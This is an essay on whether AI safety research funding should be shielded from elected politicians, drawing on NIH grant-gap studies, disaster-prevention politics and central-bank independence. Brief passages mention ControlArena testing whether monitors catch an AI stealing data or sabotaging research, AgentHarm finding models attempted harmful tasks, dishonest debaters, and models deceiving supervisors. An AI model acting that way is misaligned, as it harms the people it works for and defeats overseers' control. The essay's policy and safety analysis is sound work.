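All of these devices take power away from elected politicians, so the case for them depends on how much harm politicians do when they stop and restart research. People who favour insulation argue that one harm leads to another. Most projects are useful only once they are finished, so a government that cancels a four-year project after two years usually loses much more than half its value. A proof without its last step, for example, may be worth nothing. The team then disperses, taking skills that nobody wrote down and leaving data that few others can interpret. Younger people notice and choose other fields. The researchers who stay begin to propose work that could survive a cut, which tends to be short and predictable.

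Economists have measured some effects of interrupted funding much better than others. Their best evidence comes from American biomedicine, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes the start and end dates of its grants.

### Where laboratory staff went when grants lapsed

The main NIH grant, the R01, usually runs for four or five years and pays for much of a professor's laboratory, including postdocs (researchers with a recent doctorate on temporary contracts), graduate students and technicians. The professor can then apply to renew it. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) covers only R01s that NIH renewed, between 2005 and 2018. In about a fifth of cases, the new money started more than 30 days after the old money ended. Because all the grants were eventually renewed, comparing laboratories with and without a gap separates the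 effect of the gap from the effect of losing the grant.

The researchers identified the staff from payment records at 33 universities and followed them through tax, census and publication records. They compared how careers changed after a funding gap with how they changed over the same period in laboratories without one.

In laboratories that had only one R01 (about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories), a funding gap raised the chance that a person had no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, an increase of about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. These laboratories had seven or eight people on average, so roughly one extra person was lost to the American workforce for every four or five interrupted laboratories. For postdocs and graduate students, the rise was 6.1 points. About half of the extra people without American jobs had left the country, and most of the group published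 less afterwards. People from interrupted laboratories who still worked in the United States earned 20% less than their uninterrupted peers. Professors, who have long contracts, were no more likely to lose their jobs.

The median gap was 88 days, and gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. Interviews with six laboratory heads suggest why. One said a union contract required the university to give staff six months' warning if their funding was not secure. Another lost a technician who had started a new job by the time the money arrived. Much of the damage therefore seems to happen while nobody can promise staff that their pay will continue, and a politician's assurance that funding will return next year would not prevent it.

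Laboratories with two or more R01s had none of these losses, apparently because their heads could pay salaries from another grant. This is the best reason to believe the main result, since a general shortage of jobs would have hurt them too. The interrupted laboratories may still have differed from the others in unrecorded ways, but they were probably not weaker, since they had published slightly more beforehand.

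Funding gaps have several causes, one of which is Congress passing the federal budget late. In years when that happened, NIH started new and renewed grants later, but mid-term grants stayed on schedule. A multi-year award therefore already protects a project from annual budget disputes until the award comes up for renewal.

None of this measures what happens when a government cancels a grant for good, which ought to be worse. The evidence on the cuts and delays of 2025 is much thinner. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* (2026) reports that total NIH funding for members of the American professional association for medical physicists was about the same in fiscal 2025 as the year before, but that its make-up changed dramatically. Early-career researchers were the most exposed, because most of them depend on a first R01 grant and have no other to fall back on.

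*The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain Survey Evidence from 2025-2026* (2026) reports that about 43% of the early-career astrobiologists surveyed said delays to NASA's yearly call for research proposals had affected their careers, and 89% expected funding delays and cancellations to do so in future. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and worry is a poor guide to how many will leave. Tham and colleagues counted actual departures and found a much smaller effect, though still a damaging one.

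### Damage from a boom

A government can also disperse teams by spending too quickly. In 1998 a bipartisan group in Congress pressed for much more medical research, and by 2003 the NIH budget had grown from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Growth then almost stopped. By 2007 NIH was spending 6.6% less than in 2004 after inflation. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, used a standard model of investment to explain why this went badly:

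K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5% leave each year. It needs 50 newly trained recruits a year to stay the same size. If a government wants 1,500 scientists within five years, the field must take in 150 to 170 recruits a year. Once it reaches 1,500, it needs only 75 a year, so more than half the entry-level places disappear just as the people trained during the boom start looking for permanent jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen also assume that fast growth is disproportionately expensive, because opening five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as opening one. On that assumption, a slow, steady rise is cheapest.

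The figures after 2003 fit the model. NIH funded 24% of new proposals in 2003 and 16% in 2006. For proposals under review for the first time, the rate fell from 17% to 8%. Researchers responded by writing more proposals, and by 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two for each award they won. This took time away from research and reviewing. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter version of the argument published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Freeman and Van Reenen called the slowdown "particularly brutal" and found that much of the harm fell on people who had trained during the boom. They believe that such prospects deter students from science, but they did not measure students' choices, so this is one of the weaker parts of their argument. They also found little clear evidence that the doubling had raised scientific output, though they admit that nobody knows what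 would have happened without it.

A law guaranteeing the NIH a fixed sum, the simplest form of insulation, would have made almost no difference, because the harm came from a surge in funding followed by a freeze. In cash terms, the agency's budget never fell by more than 0.1% in any year from 2004 to 2007. Freeman and Van Reenen propose that governments raise spending gradually towards a chosen share of national income. They also suggest adding a small payment to each grant, which universities would save and use to support researchers when budgets stop growing.

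Britain's AI Security Institute could face the same problem. If the extra £120 million the government promised in October 2026 arrives within two or three years and the budget then levels off, the institute may have hired people it cannot keep.

### Safer projects

Researchers who fear losing their funding may avoid ambitious questions. This loss is the hardest to see, because nobody records the projects scientists decide not to propose. Freeman and Van Reenen thought that falling success rates might have had this effect, but did not measure it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, came closer to measuring it by comparing two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appoints scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and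 more specific goals.

Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on ordinary grants. After adjusting for differences in the scientists' earlier records, they estimated that HHMI scientists published about 39% more papers, and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations. HHMI scientists also moved into new topics more often and had more failures, as one would expect of people taking bigger risks.

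HHMI may have selected scientists who were about to do their best work anyway, even if their earlier publications did not show it. HHMI also gives its scientists a lot of money, so it is hard to separate the effect of freedom from the effect of the budget. The science blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and notes that Azoulay himself doubts how well the model would scale beyond a narrow elite. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, so a government that lengthened its grants should not expect to double the amount of top research it funds.

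Neither group of biologists had funding that depended on an election. Political risk could affect researchers differently, by pushing them towards subjects that any government would support. In AI safety, that would favour work on cyberattacks and biological weapons over work on biased outputs, regardless of which was more useful.

### What carries over to AI

When funding is interrupted, biologists can lose animals and cell lines that took years to develop. AI researchers have few equivalents, since another team can usually rerun saved code. But an AI testing institute also depends on agreements with companies for early access to models and on working relationships with intelligence agencies, and neither can be saved like code.

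The finding about single grants probably carries over best, because it depends on payroll and has little to do with biology. The American testing centre relies on one small appropriation and a temporary loan, so it is in much the same position as a laboratory with one R01 and would have almost no other money for salaries if Congress were late. Civil servants on permanent contracts would be safer than temporary staff, just as professors were.

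The Alignment Project, which the British institute runs to fund outside research, is better protected against interruptions because it has several backers. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* lists among them the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the British research agency ARIA, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. If one government withdrew, some of the money would remain, but companies that sell AI systems would then be paying for a larger share of the research into whether those systems are safe.

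### How long AI safety research takes

Much AI safety research does not take long, so arguments about long-term research do not apply to it. *Our Research Agenda*, the 2025 programme of the British institute AISI, includes work on very different timescales. It gives no timetable for most of this work, so the durations are rough estimates.

Testing a model takes weeks or months. AISI calls its pre-release testing "time-bound" because it has to fit between the day a company shares a model and the day it launches. By 2025 the institute had more than 80 automated tests of hacking ability and also had experts probe models by hand. If a government stops this work for six months, it loses few unfinished projects, but it gets no independent warning about the models that companies launch in the meantime. The team could restart quickly if its members were still there.

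Building safeguards usually takes months, and sometimes a year or two. AISI's researchers attack the protections that companies put around their models, and they tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter dangerous requests and answers. They also published AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI systems that can act on their own, and found that leading models attempted surprisingly many of them. Another team built ControlArena, a set of simulated company computer systems, to check whether monitoring would catch an AI system trying to steal data or sabotage research. A funding gap would delay these tools, but AISI has released some of them openly, so outsiders could continue the work.

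Basic research on alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do not try to cause harm, can take many years. AISI's alignment team is looking for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a system must have some property, such as answering honestly, if its training has converged (run until further training changes nothing important). The team then needs experiments to show that real training gets close enough to convergence for the proof to matter.

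One approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that a person could spot a lie in a debate without being able to work out the truth alone. Work on it continued as Irving moved from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and then to Britain's AISI, but it was still unfinished in 2025. AISI was then working on a serious obstacle, which is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute it.

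Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, has a similar timescale. One open problem in AISI's *Interpretability* is how to show that a lie-detection method that works on current models will also work on later ones.

The evidence on interruptions therefore supports long-term protection much more strongly for alignment and interpretability grants than for a testing centre's list of tasks. In the United States, the centre mainly tests models, while basic research depends more on agencies such as the National Science Foundation. AISI's *Our priority research areas* shows that Britain also pays for some of its long-term work through grants. These fund research on ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, or to design systems that never attempt them. AISI closed applications between rounds and expected to reopen them in summer 2026,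 so even a well-funded programme can leave applicants waiting.

### Money that outlasts its purpose

Critics of long funding guarantees can argue that AI changes so fast that a budget fixed for ten years may protect work that is obsolete after two. AISI's own agenda supports this argument. AISI called it "a snapshot in time", expected the list of risks to change, and wrote that evaluators had needed to "radically adapt" over the previous two years. The institute's tests for criminal misuse still covered only single text exchanges, and it was planning to add images, audio and video. If Parliament had written a ten-year testing programme into law in 2023, much of it would have concerned chatbots answering one question at a time. Basic research can go out of date too, since a proof about one training method is less useful once companies switch to another.

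Urgency strengthens the objection, because if the loss of control that the British institute's directors warned about comes within a few years, many results funded by a budget guaranteed until 2036 will come too late. But the same possibility makes an interruption now more harmful, because there may be no time to make up a lost year. AISI has also written that the gap between what AI systems can do and the measures for making them safe is "growing fast". Short timelines are a reason to guarantee funding for the next few years and to care much less about guaranteeing it for the end of the decade.

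Supporters of insulation reply that a government can protect people without protecting projects. It could guarantee a research body's payroll for five years, longer than a presidential term, while managers started and ended projects every year. HHMI does something close to this with individual scientists, and the experience of laboratories with several R01s suggests that most of the damage from an interruption disappears when salaries continue. AISI has also changed direction while remaining the same institution, adding work on criminal misuse and on AI's effects across society after its founding. Of the four decisions, the government would protect how much money there is and leave open which problems it funds.

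This reply answers most of the objection, but skills can also go out of date, and managers would have to be willing to retrain or replace staff whose pay is guaranteed. The amount of funding could be wrong too. If Congress had fixed the American centre's budget at $10 million for ten years in 2024, that would have looked too small by 2026. A minimum that legislators can raise avoids this problem.

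Private companies would probably also limit the damage an interruption does to AI safety research. In the NIH data, people who left interrupted laboratories did not move into American industry, and this group's employment there fell. AI safety researchers have better options. AISI hired many of its experts from companies and universities, and if the government cut their jobs, a company would probably hire them within months at higher pay. Their skills would stay in the field, and a student choosing a career has less to fear from politics than a biology postdoc does.

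The government would lose more, because it would have to compete with those salaries to rebuild its team. Companies have reasons to continue work on safeguards and interpretability, which can make their products more reliable, but they cannot replace independent testing. An evaluator who once tested a company's models for the government might end up testing them as the company's employee, and the company would then decide whether anyone outside saw the results.

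## The case for delegating the decisions to experts

The case for delegation depends largely on politicians giving too little weight to the harm done by interruptions in funding. Supporters argue that politicians undervalue prevention because elections reward other things, and that they cannot make believable promises about later decisions. Unelected officials should have less of both problems. Economists and political scientists have tested these arguments mainly with evidence from natural disasters and inflation.

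### Why elections may reward too little prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward a president's party for protecting them from disasters. They matched federal disaster spending in each county with its vote in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who have lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. They compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties could not produce the results.

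The president's party gained votes in counties where disaster relief spending rose. An increase from $1 to $10 a person added about 0.8 percentage points to the party's share of a county's vote, and roughly $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes, although each dollar prevented about $7 of damage over one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

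The $15 figure is an average for projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project funded would probably save less. Even so, Healy and Malhotra calculated that spending another $1 per person on preparedness, about $291 million, would have produced a net gain of roughly $4 billion.

They also tried to find out why voters behaved this way. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the work began and ended within one president's term, so confusion about who deserved the credit was probably not the reason. Relief in the year before an election counted about as much as relief over the previous three years, so voters had not forgotten the earlier money. The clearest difference was that voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals and ignored relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris. AI safety research has almost no individual beneficiaries of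 this kind. If an institute finds a flaw in a company's model and the company fixes it, nobody can identify the people whom an attacker would otherwise have harmed.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) found that voters do want prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. The respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Real votes gave the survey some support. The researchers found only 11 state referendums on disaster prevention, but voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects.

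The two studies are compatible if voters rarely hear about prevention. Survey respondents learned what each governor had done, but few real voters know who paid for a flood wall. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation, and cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) also found that telling Americans more about the cost and effectiveness of protective measures changed support for those measures in the expected direction.

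If politicians underfund something that voters want, experts who spend more on it are carrying out the voters' wishes. This is a better argument for delegation than one that assumes voters are foolish. It also suggests an easier remedy than delegation, telling voters what prevention achieves. For an AI institute, that would mean protecting its freedom to publish before its budget, since voters who knew what its testers had found might defend the budget themselves.

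Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, offer a less hopeful explanation. In their formal model, fully rational voters know that politicians spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect those politicians anyway and would punish one who spent more. Voters cannot see a politician's motives, so they cannot tell whether a large prevention budget comes from a conscientious leader or from one who wants to enrich contractors. If this is right, publicity about spending would not be enough, and a body with no friends to reward might be able to spend money that voters would not trust a politician to spend.

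Politicians sometimes invest heavily in prevention, usually after a highly visible disaster. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after the attacks of September 2001, which may have received too much attention. Public concern can fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees and flood defences among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but not enough to explain the whole drop. A serious AI accident might similarly bring a rush of money for preventing that one kind of accident, followed by neglect. A multi-year budget would smooth out these swings.

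However, underfunding is not inevitable. British ministers from both main parties have increased their institute's budget without an AI disaster to prompt them.

Prevention can also have organised opponents. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose publishing a safety finding were worth £2 to each of 60 million people and cost one company £50 million. The public would gain £120 million in total, but the company would hire lobbyists to oppose publication, and hardly anyone would write to a minister over £2.

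AI companies have no reason to oppose all AI safety research. Government testers find faults in their products at no charge, and some companies pay for outside research themselves. Companies have more reason to resist a public report on those faults, or research that makes a profitable product look dangerous. Olson's argument therefore applies more to what the institute studies and publishes than to the size of its budget.

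### Promises that a government gains by breaking

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that even a well-meaning and well-informed government can fail to carry out its best plan. In one of their examples, a government does not want people to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. People build there anyway, because they know the government will want to protect the houses once they are standing.

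Their best-known example is inflation. Workers and firms first agree wages for the coming year. If they believe the government's promise of 2% inflation, they settle for modest pay rises. The government then decides how much inflation to allow. Because wages are already fixed, letting prices rise by 5% makes labour cheaper and creates some jobs for a while. Workers expect this, so they demand pay rises to match 5% inflation. The country ends up with 5% inflation and no extra jobs, which is worse than if the government had been unable to break its promise.

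A government that tests AI models can have the same problem with publication. Suppose it first promises to publish every result. If people believe the promise, customers and foreign governments trust its favourable reports, which benefits it by 10 units. Its testing institute then finds a serious fault in a model from an important national company. Publishing would leave the government 6 units worse off, through embarrassment and lost investment. Silence would do it no harm, because outsiders do not know that there is a finding. The government therefore stays silent. Outsiders expect this, so they ignore the favourable reports too, and the government loses the 10-unit benefit.

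If the chance of such a fault is 30%, a government that could not withhold results would expect to gain 10 − 0.3 × 6 = 8.2 units, while one that could withhold them would get nothing. The second government would therefore do better if somebody else controlled publication.

Recruitment creates a similar problem. A researcher who leaves a well-paid company job for a five-year government project will find it hard to regain what she gave up. Once she has moved, ministers can switch her to a more popular subject with few consequences for themselves. If she expects that, she will ask for much higher pay or stay where she is.

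In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed that a government control inflation by appointing a central banker who dislikes it more than the public does, and then leaving that person alone. Workers would believe a promise of low inflation because the banker would not be tempted to break it. But Rogoff also found that such a banker does too little about unemployment when a shock hits the economy, so the best appointee dislikes inflation only somewhat more than the public does. The nearest equivalent in AI safety funding would be a director who worries more about catastrophic accidents than most voters do. That director would resist pressure to hide bad news, but might also be slow to respond when the public reasonably wanted more work on fraud.

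A commitment problem exists only if the government that breaks a promise would have been better off unable to break it. Many reversals do not meet that condition. When Britain's Labour government dropped work on bias, voters had just elected it, and its priorities differed from those of the government that started the work. The American centre's partial silence in 2026 fits the definition better. The administration had welcomed the centre's published findings the year before, but the centre's praise for American models is less useful to the government if the centre publishes mainly when the news suits the government.

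### The evidence from central banks

Central banks are the main test of whether delegation solves a commitment problem. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known comparison in 1993, covering 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, had average inflation of about 3%. Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent, had about 8%. Independence seemed to lower inflation without slowing growth or raising unemployment.

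Later researchers were less sure that independence lowered inflation. Adam Posen argued in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993) that some countries had powerful financial industries that opposed inflation and could have produced both the independent bank and the low inflation. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that legal independence explained little once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. The strongest reply came from Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan, who combined 59 studies in 2010. They found that journals had favoured studies with the expected result, but that a real effect on inflation remained after they corrected for this.

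The most useful finding for AI institutes may come from a 1992 study of central banks by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where turnover among central bank heads was a better predictor of inflation. By that measure, the American testing centre had very little independence in 2026, when it had two directors and an acting director within about four months.

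Independent central banks also have limited freedom. In Britain the government chooses the inflation target, and the Bank of England sets the interest rate to meet it. Economists call this instrument independence, as opposed to goal independence. Applied to AI safety research, it would let ministers decide that the institute should study biological weapons and let scientists decide how to do so and whom to fund. Much of the quarrel over AI institutes has been about their goals, which central-bank independence usually leaves to politicians.

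### Two models of when unelected officials decide better

Economists have also tried to work out in general which decisions a society should leave to officials whom nobody elects. Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, published in 2007, compare two kinds of official who want different rewards. The politician wants to win the next election. The bureaucrat wants professional peers to think highly of him, perhaps because that brings a better job. A simplified version of the model starts with

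y = θ + a + ε

where y is the result that everyone sees, θ is the official's ability, a is his effort and ε is luck. Nobody knows θ for certain, including the official. Ability varies between people with variance σ², and luck varies with variance τ².

A bureaucrat's peers credit part of a surprisingly good result to ability and the rest to luck. If ability has variance σ² and luck has variance τ², the share they credit to ability is σ² / (σ² + τ²), so an extra unit of effort adds that much to the bureaucrat's reputation. A politician wins if the result beats what voters would expect from an average rival, and an extra unit of effort raises his chance of winning by about 0.4 / √(σ² + τ²).

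Suppose that both officials value their rewards equally and that τ is 1. If people differ little in ability, with σ at 0.5, an extra unit of effort brings the bureaucrat 0.2 and the politician 0.36, so the politician works harder. If people differ a lot, with σ at 2, it brings the bureaucrat 0.8 and the politician only 0.18, so the bureaucrat works harder. Results then reveal a great deal about ability, which is what the bureaucrat's peers care about. The politician gains less from extra effort because his chances depend mostly on an ability he cannot change.

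Alesina and Tabellini conclude that a bureaucrat is a better choice than a politician for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, or in which it is very uncertain whether the person in charge has the right abilities. Designing a test for whether a model is deceiving its supervisors seems to be such a task. But Alesina and Tabellini assume that the bureaucrat's peers admire the same results that the public needs. If AI researchers admire an elegant proof more than a dull test that catches a real fault, the bureaucrat will put more effort into the proof.

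The working-paper version, *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini 2004), has a longer list of conditions, and they do not all favour the same choice for AI. Politicians are preferable where flexibility is valuable, where there is no commitment problem, where no small but powerful interest has a large stake, and where good decisions involve trade-offs with other policies and compensation for those who lose. The AI industry's stake and the temptation to hide bad results favour experts. The speed at which AI changes and the need to weigh the research budget against hospitals and schools favour politicians.

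Politicians may also delegate the wrong things. In the 2007 model, they prefer to keep control of policies that redistribute money, even when society would gain from delegating them. Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, found that politicians who want to stay in office will give up some decisions, but generally not the ones society would benefit most from delegating. A minister who offers independence may therefore be giving up only the decisions that bring blame.

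*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) studies the danger that an elected official will do what is popular while knowing that it is wrong. In its model, an official chooses between two actions and knows which is better for the public, while voters can only guess. The popular action is right with probability p > 1/2. The official shares the public's interests with probability π, and otherwise prefers the wrong action. Voters see his choice but do not learn whether it was right until after the election.

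The official gets satisfaction G from doing what he prefers, plus other benefits R from holding office. He values the next term at a fraction β of the present one. If β × (G + R) is greater than G, he will take the popular action to stay in office. Maskin and Tirole call this pandering.

An official who never faces voters makes the right choice with probability π in each of two terms, for an average of 2π right choices. A pandering politician follows public opinion, which is right with probability p, in the first term and his own preference in the second, so he averages p + π. The unelected official therefore does better whenever π is greater than p. If p is 0.6 and π is 0.8, the official averages 1.6 right choices and the panderer averages 1.4.

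Elections help when officials care less about staying in office. They then act on their own preferences in the first term, so an unpopular choice suggests that an official may not share the public's interests. Voters replace the officials who look worse, which raises the average to about 1.63 with the same numbers. Accountability can therefore lead to better officials, though it can also distort their decisions.

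Maskin and Tirole conclude that the case for leaving decisions to unaccountable officials is strongest when voters know little about which action is right, learning more is hard, and feedback is slow. Much AI safety research meets all three conditions. They also consider the risk that elected officials may neglect a minority to please the majority. Research on AI systems that treat minorities unfairly might therefore be safer with an unelected official who cares about it.

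They warn that the most important decisions should generally stay with people whom voters can remove, and that unelected officials should have less discretion than elected ones. The comparison also depends on π, and nobody can measure how closely an AI expert's interests match the public's. If π were 0.55 in the example, the unelected official would do worse than the pandering politician.

### Tucker's conditions and the four decisions

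In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set strict conditions for when a democracy can legitimately hand power to people it cannot vote out. Legislators should be able to state a goal that outsiders can monitor. The public's preferences should be settled, and there should be a real commitment problem. People should be confident that the available instruments work. The unelected officials should not have to make large choices about values or who gains and loses.

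Tucker wrote mainly about central banks and regulators, but his conditions also separate the four decisions about AI safety research.

| Condition | How much money | Which problems | Who receives it | What may be published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal that outsiders can monitor | Partly: anyone can check the sum, but not whether it is enough | No: there is no agreed measure of success | Partly: auditors can check the procedure, but results take years | Yes: a missed deadline is easy to see |
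| Settled preferences | Partly: both main parties in each country have kept an institute, at very different budgets | No: governments disagree about bias, crime and foreign models | Mostly: few people openly defend giving grants to friends | Partly: most people accept secrecy about dangerous details, but not about embarrassing ones |
| Real commitment problem | Yes for long projects, much less for testing | Seldom: most changes reflect honest disagreement | Yes: politicians can gain by rewarding supporters | Yes: hiding a bad result is tempting once it exists |
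| Instruments that work | Partly: steady money keeps teams together but does not ensure useful results | No: experts disagree about which methods will work | Mostly: specialists can usually recognise a weak proposal | Mostly: readers can act on a report, if it does not help attackers |
| No large choice about values or winners and losers | No in principle, though the sums are small | No | Mostly | Mostly, though a report can damage one company and help another |

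Decisions about publication best fit the conditions for delegation, followed by the choice of recipients. The choice of problems meets almost none of the conditions. The budget is harder to classify. Legislators normally decide how to divide public money, but they could guarantee a minimum for a few years without giving up the right to set the total. That would transfer much less power than letting a board choose its own budget.

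Elected officials who choose funding recipients may be tempted to use the money to win votes. *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, by Maskin and Tirole, models an official who spends on selected groups to show that she shares their concerns, which helps her win re-election. A minister could use AI research centres in this way by opening one in a marginal constituency. Having experts choose the recipients would limit this while still letting ministers set the overall subject of the research.

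The comparison with monetary policy fails mainly on the first condition. Statisticians measure inflation every month using a published method, and anyone can compare the figure with the target. In Britain, if inflation is more than one percentage point from its 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write to the finance minister to explain why. Politicians can therefore leave the bank alone between reports and still know whether it is succeeding.

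AI safety research has no number that reliably measures its success. An institute could count the models it tests, but a larger count might mean shallower tests. It could count the faults it finds, but a higher total could mean better testers or worse models. Counting accidents would not work either, because the worst ones have not happened, and a year without them might be due to research, company precautions or luck. If the institute's budget depended on any of these numbers, its staff would have a reason to improve the number whether or not that made anyone safer.

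Interest rates are also a familiar tool. Economists disagree about how much and how quickly raising them lowers inflation, but nearly all agree that it does. Nobody has comparable evidence that a particular alignment technique will make a much more capable AI system safe, and the directors of Britain's institute have said so.

Most economists think central banks face no permanent trade-off between lower inflation and more jobs, so experts who manage inflation do not have to choose between groups of people in the long run. Experts who move AI testers from work on biased hiring tools to work on cyberattacks do have to make that choice, because the move helps one group of potential victims and hurts another, and expertise alone cannot settle which group should come first.

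In one respect an AI institute is easier to insulate than a central bank. An institute that only tests and reports cannot compel anybody to do anything, while a rise in interest rates affects everyone with a variable-rate mortgage. Tucker's worry about power therefore applies less to an advisory body.

### Who makes this case about AI

The clearest British proposal came from the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written when the new Labour government was planning an AI bill. It recommended that Parliament turn the AI Safety Institute into an independent technical body with "operational freedom and limited political control". The body would develop testing methods, help to set international standards and support outside assessors, but it would not regulate companies or enforce anything.

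The paper argued that independence would keep the testing institute on good terms with the AI companies, and that regulatory powers would damage that trust. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, although the Tony Blair Institute said that contributing did not mean agreeing with every point. Companies have an obvious interest in a testing body that cannot punish them. That does not make the proposal wrong, since testers need the companies to share their models, but the argument has little to do with elections, broken promises or protecting the public from short-sighted ministers.

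The paper's best evidence was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier British advisory body. The government had meant to make it independent but never did, and the authors believed this had made it less effective. They urged ministers not to repeat the mistake with the AI institute, but the institute never became independent either. As a model, they suggested the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' health records. The post is legally independent of the health department and has no regulatory powers.

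The same paper contains a strong reason for caution. It said there was no consensus about which AI risks were most urgent, and major uncertainty about how to evaluate future systems. These gaps make Tucker's conditions hard to meet for the choice of problems. The paper partly allowed for this by asking for flexible legislation that left technical details to expert bodies, and by asking the institute to tell the public more about how it used its money.

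Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) asked Congress to make the American institute permanent in law, fund it adequately and staff it with well-paid "nonpartisan technical experts". Its main argument was that customers would be more willing to buy AI products if a trusted government body tested them, as NIST already tests facial recognition software.

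Brookings also wanted the agency's experts to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, and called the idea that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity speculative and a distraction. In November 2026 the directors of Britain's institute warned the prime minister about loss of control. If Congress had written Brookings's 2025 view into a charter, American experts might have found it harder to study a danger that their British counterparts now take seriously. Nonpartisan experts can still disagree about what matters, and whoever drafts the charter will favour one side.

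Obernolte, whose bill would establish the American centre in law, argues for continuity. At the hearing that MeriTalk covered, he said it was unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency, and that the government needed one with a "long-term mission". A lasting agency would spare the country the cost of rebuilding. Kratsios agreed there that Congress should pass such a law, but wanted the centre to focus on technical standards. A law on those terms might make it harder for a later government to expand the centre's safety research.

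Some advocates no longer rely on government agencies to be independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode agencies' neutral technical oversight. It cites the ruling on presidential dismissals and *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision that told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. It proposes that private auditors test AI models, and that a federal clearinghouse accredit the auditors and assign them to companies so that developers cannot choose a lenient one.

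Companies would fund the auditors through fees, so the money would not depend on an annual vote in Congress, and a hostile president would be less of a threat. But the scheme would be voluntary, and a company that disliked its results might leave, so the auditors would have more reason to fear losing a large customer.

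## What control by elected politicians protects

Every form of delegation gives decisions to people whom voters cannot remove. Defenders of political control object that someone voters can remove should answer for taxpayers' money, and that experts have no special authority to decide which AI harms matter most. They add that politicians can correct experts who are wrong, and that leaders pay more attention to a body that works close to them.

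### Someone voters can remove

Citizens must pay taxes whether or not they like how the government spends them, but they can vote out the people responsible. If ministers have no power over an unelected board that wastes the money, voters have nobody to punish. This principle applies even though the sums here are small, with the American testing centre costing each resident about three cents a year.

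Americans had this argument in the 1940s, over what became the National Science Foundation. In *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had run the government's wartime research, proposed a foundation to fund basic research. The president would choose about nine board members from outside government, and the board would choose the director. Bush wanted funding to be stable for years at a time and universities to control their own research. But he also wrote that the foundation must be responsible to the president and Congress.

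Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, had been working on a rival plan since 1942. He thought large companies and a few leading universities had taken too much of the wartime money. He wanted the president to appoint the foundation's director, and advisers to come from outside science, including representatives of workers and consumers. The foundation would spread its grants around the country and support the social sciences, and the public would generally own the patents on research it had paid for.

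In 1947 Congress passed a bill closer to Bush's plan. The Senate had approved its version by 79 votes to 8, but President Truman refused to sign the final bill and explained why in a message (Truman Library, 1947). The bill gave the foundation's powers to 24 part-time members who had to meet only once a year. They would elect nine of themselves to an executive committee, which had to meet six times a year and would usually appoint the director. The president would appoint the 24 members but would have little control over them afterwards, and none over the director. Truman thought this implied "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes". He also warned that most members would work for institutions eligible for the grants. He wanted eminent scientists to advise and full-time officials to take responsibility.

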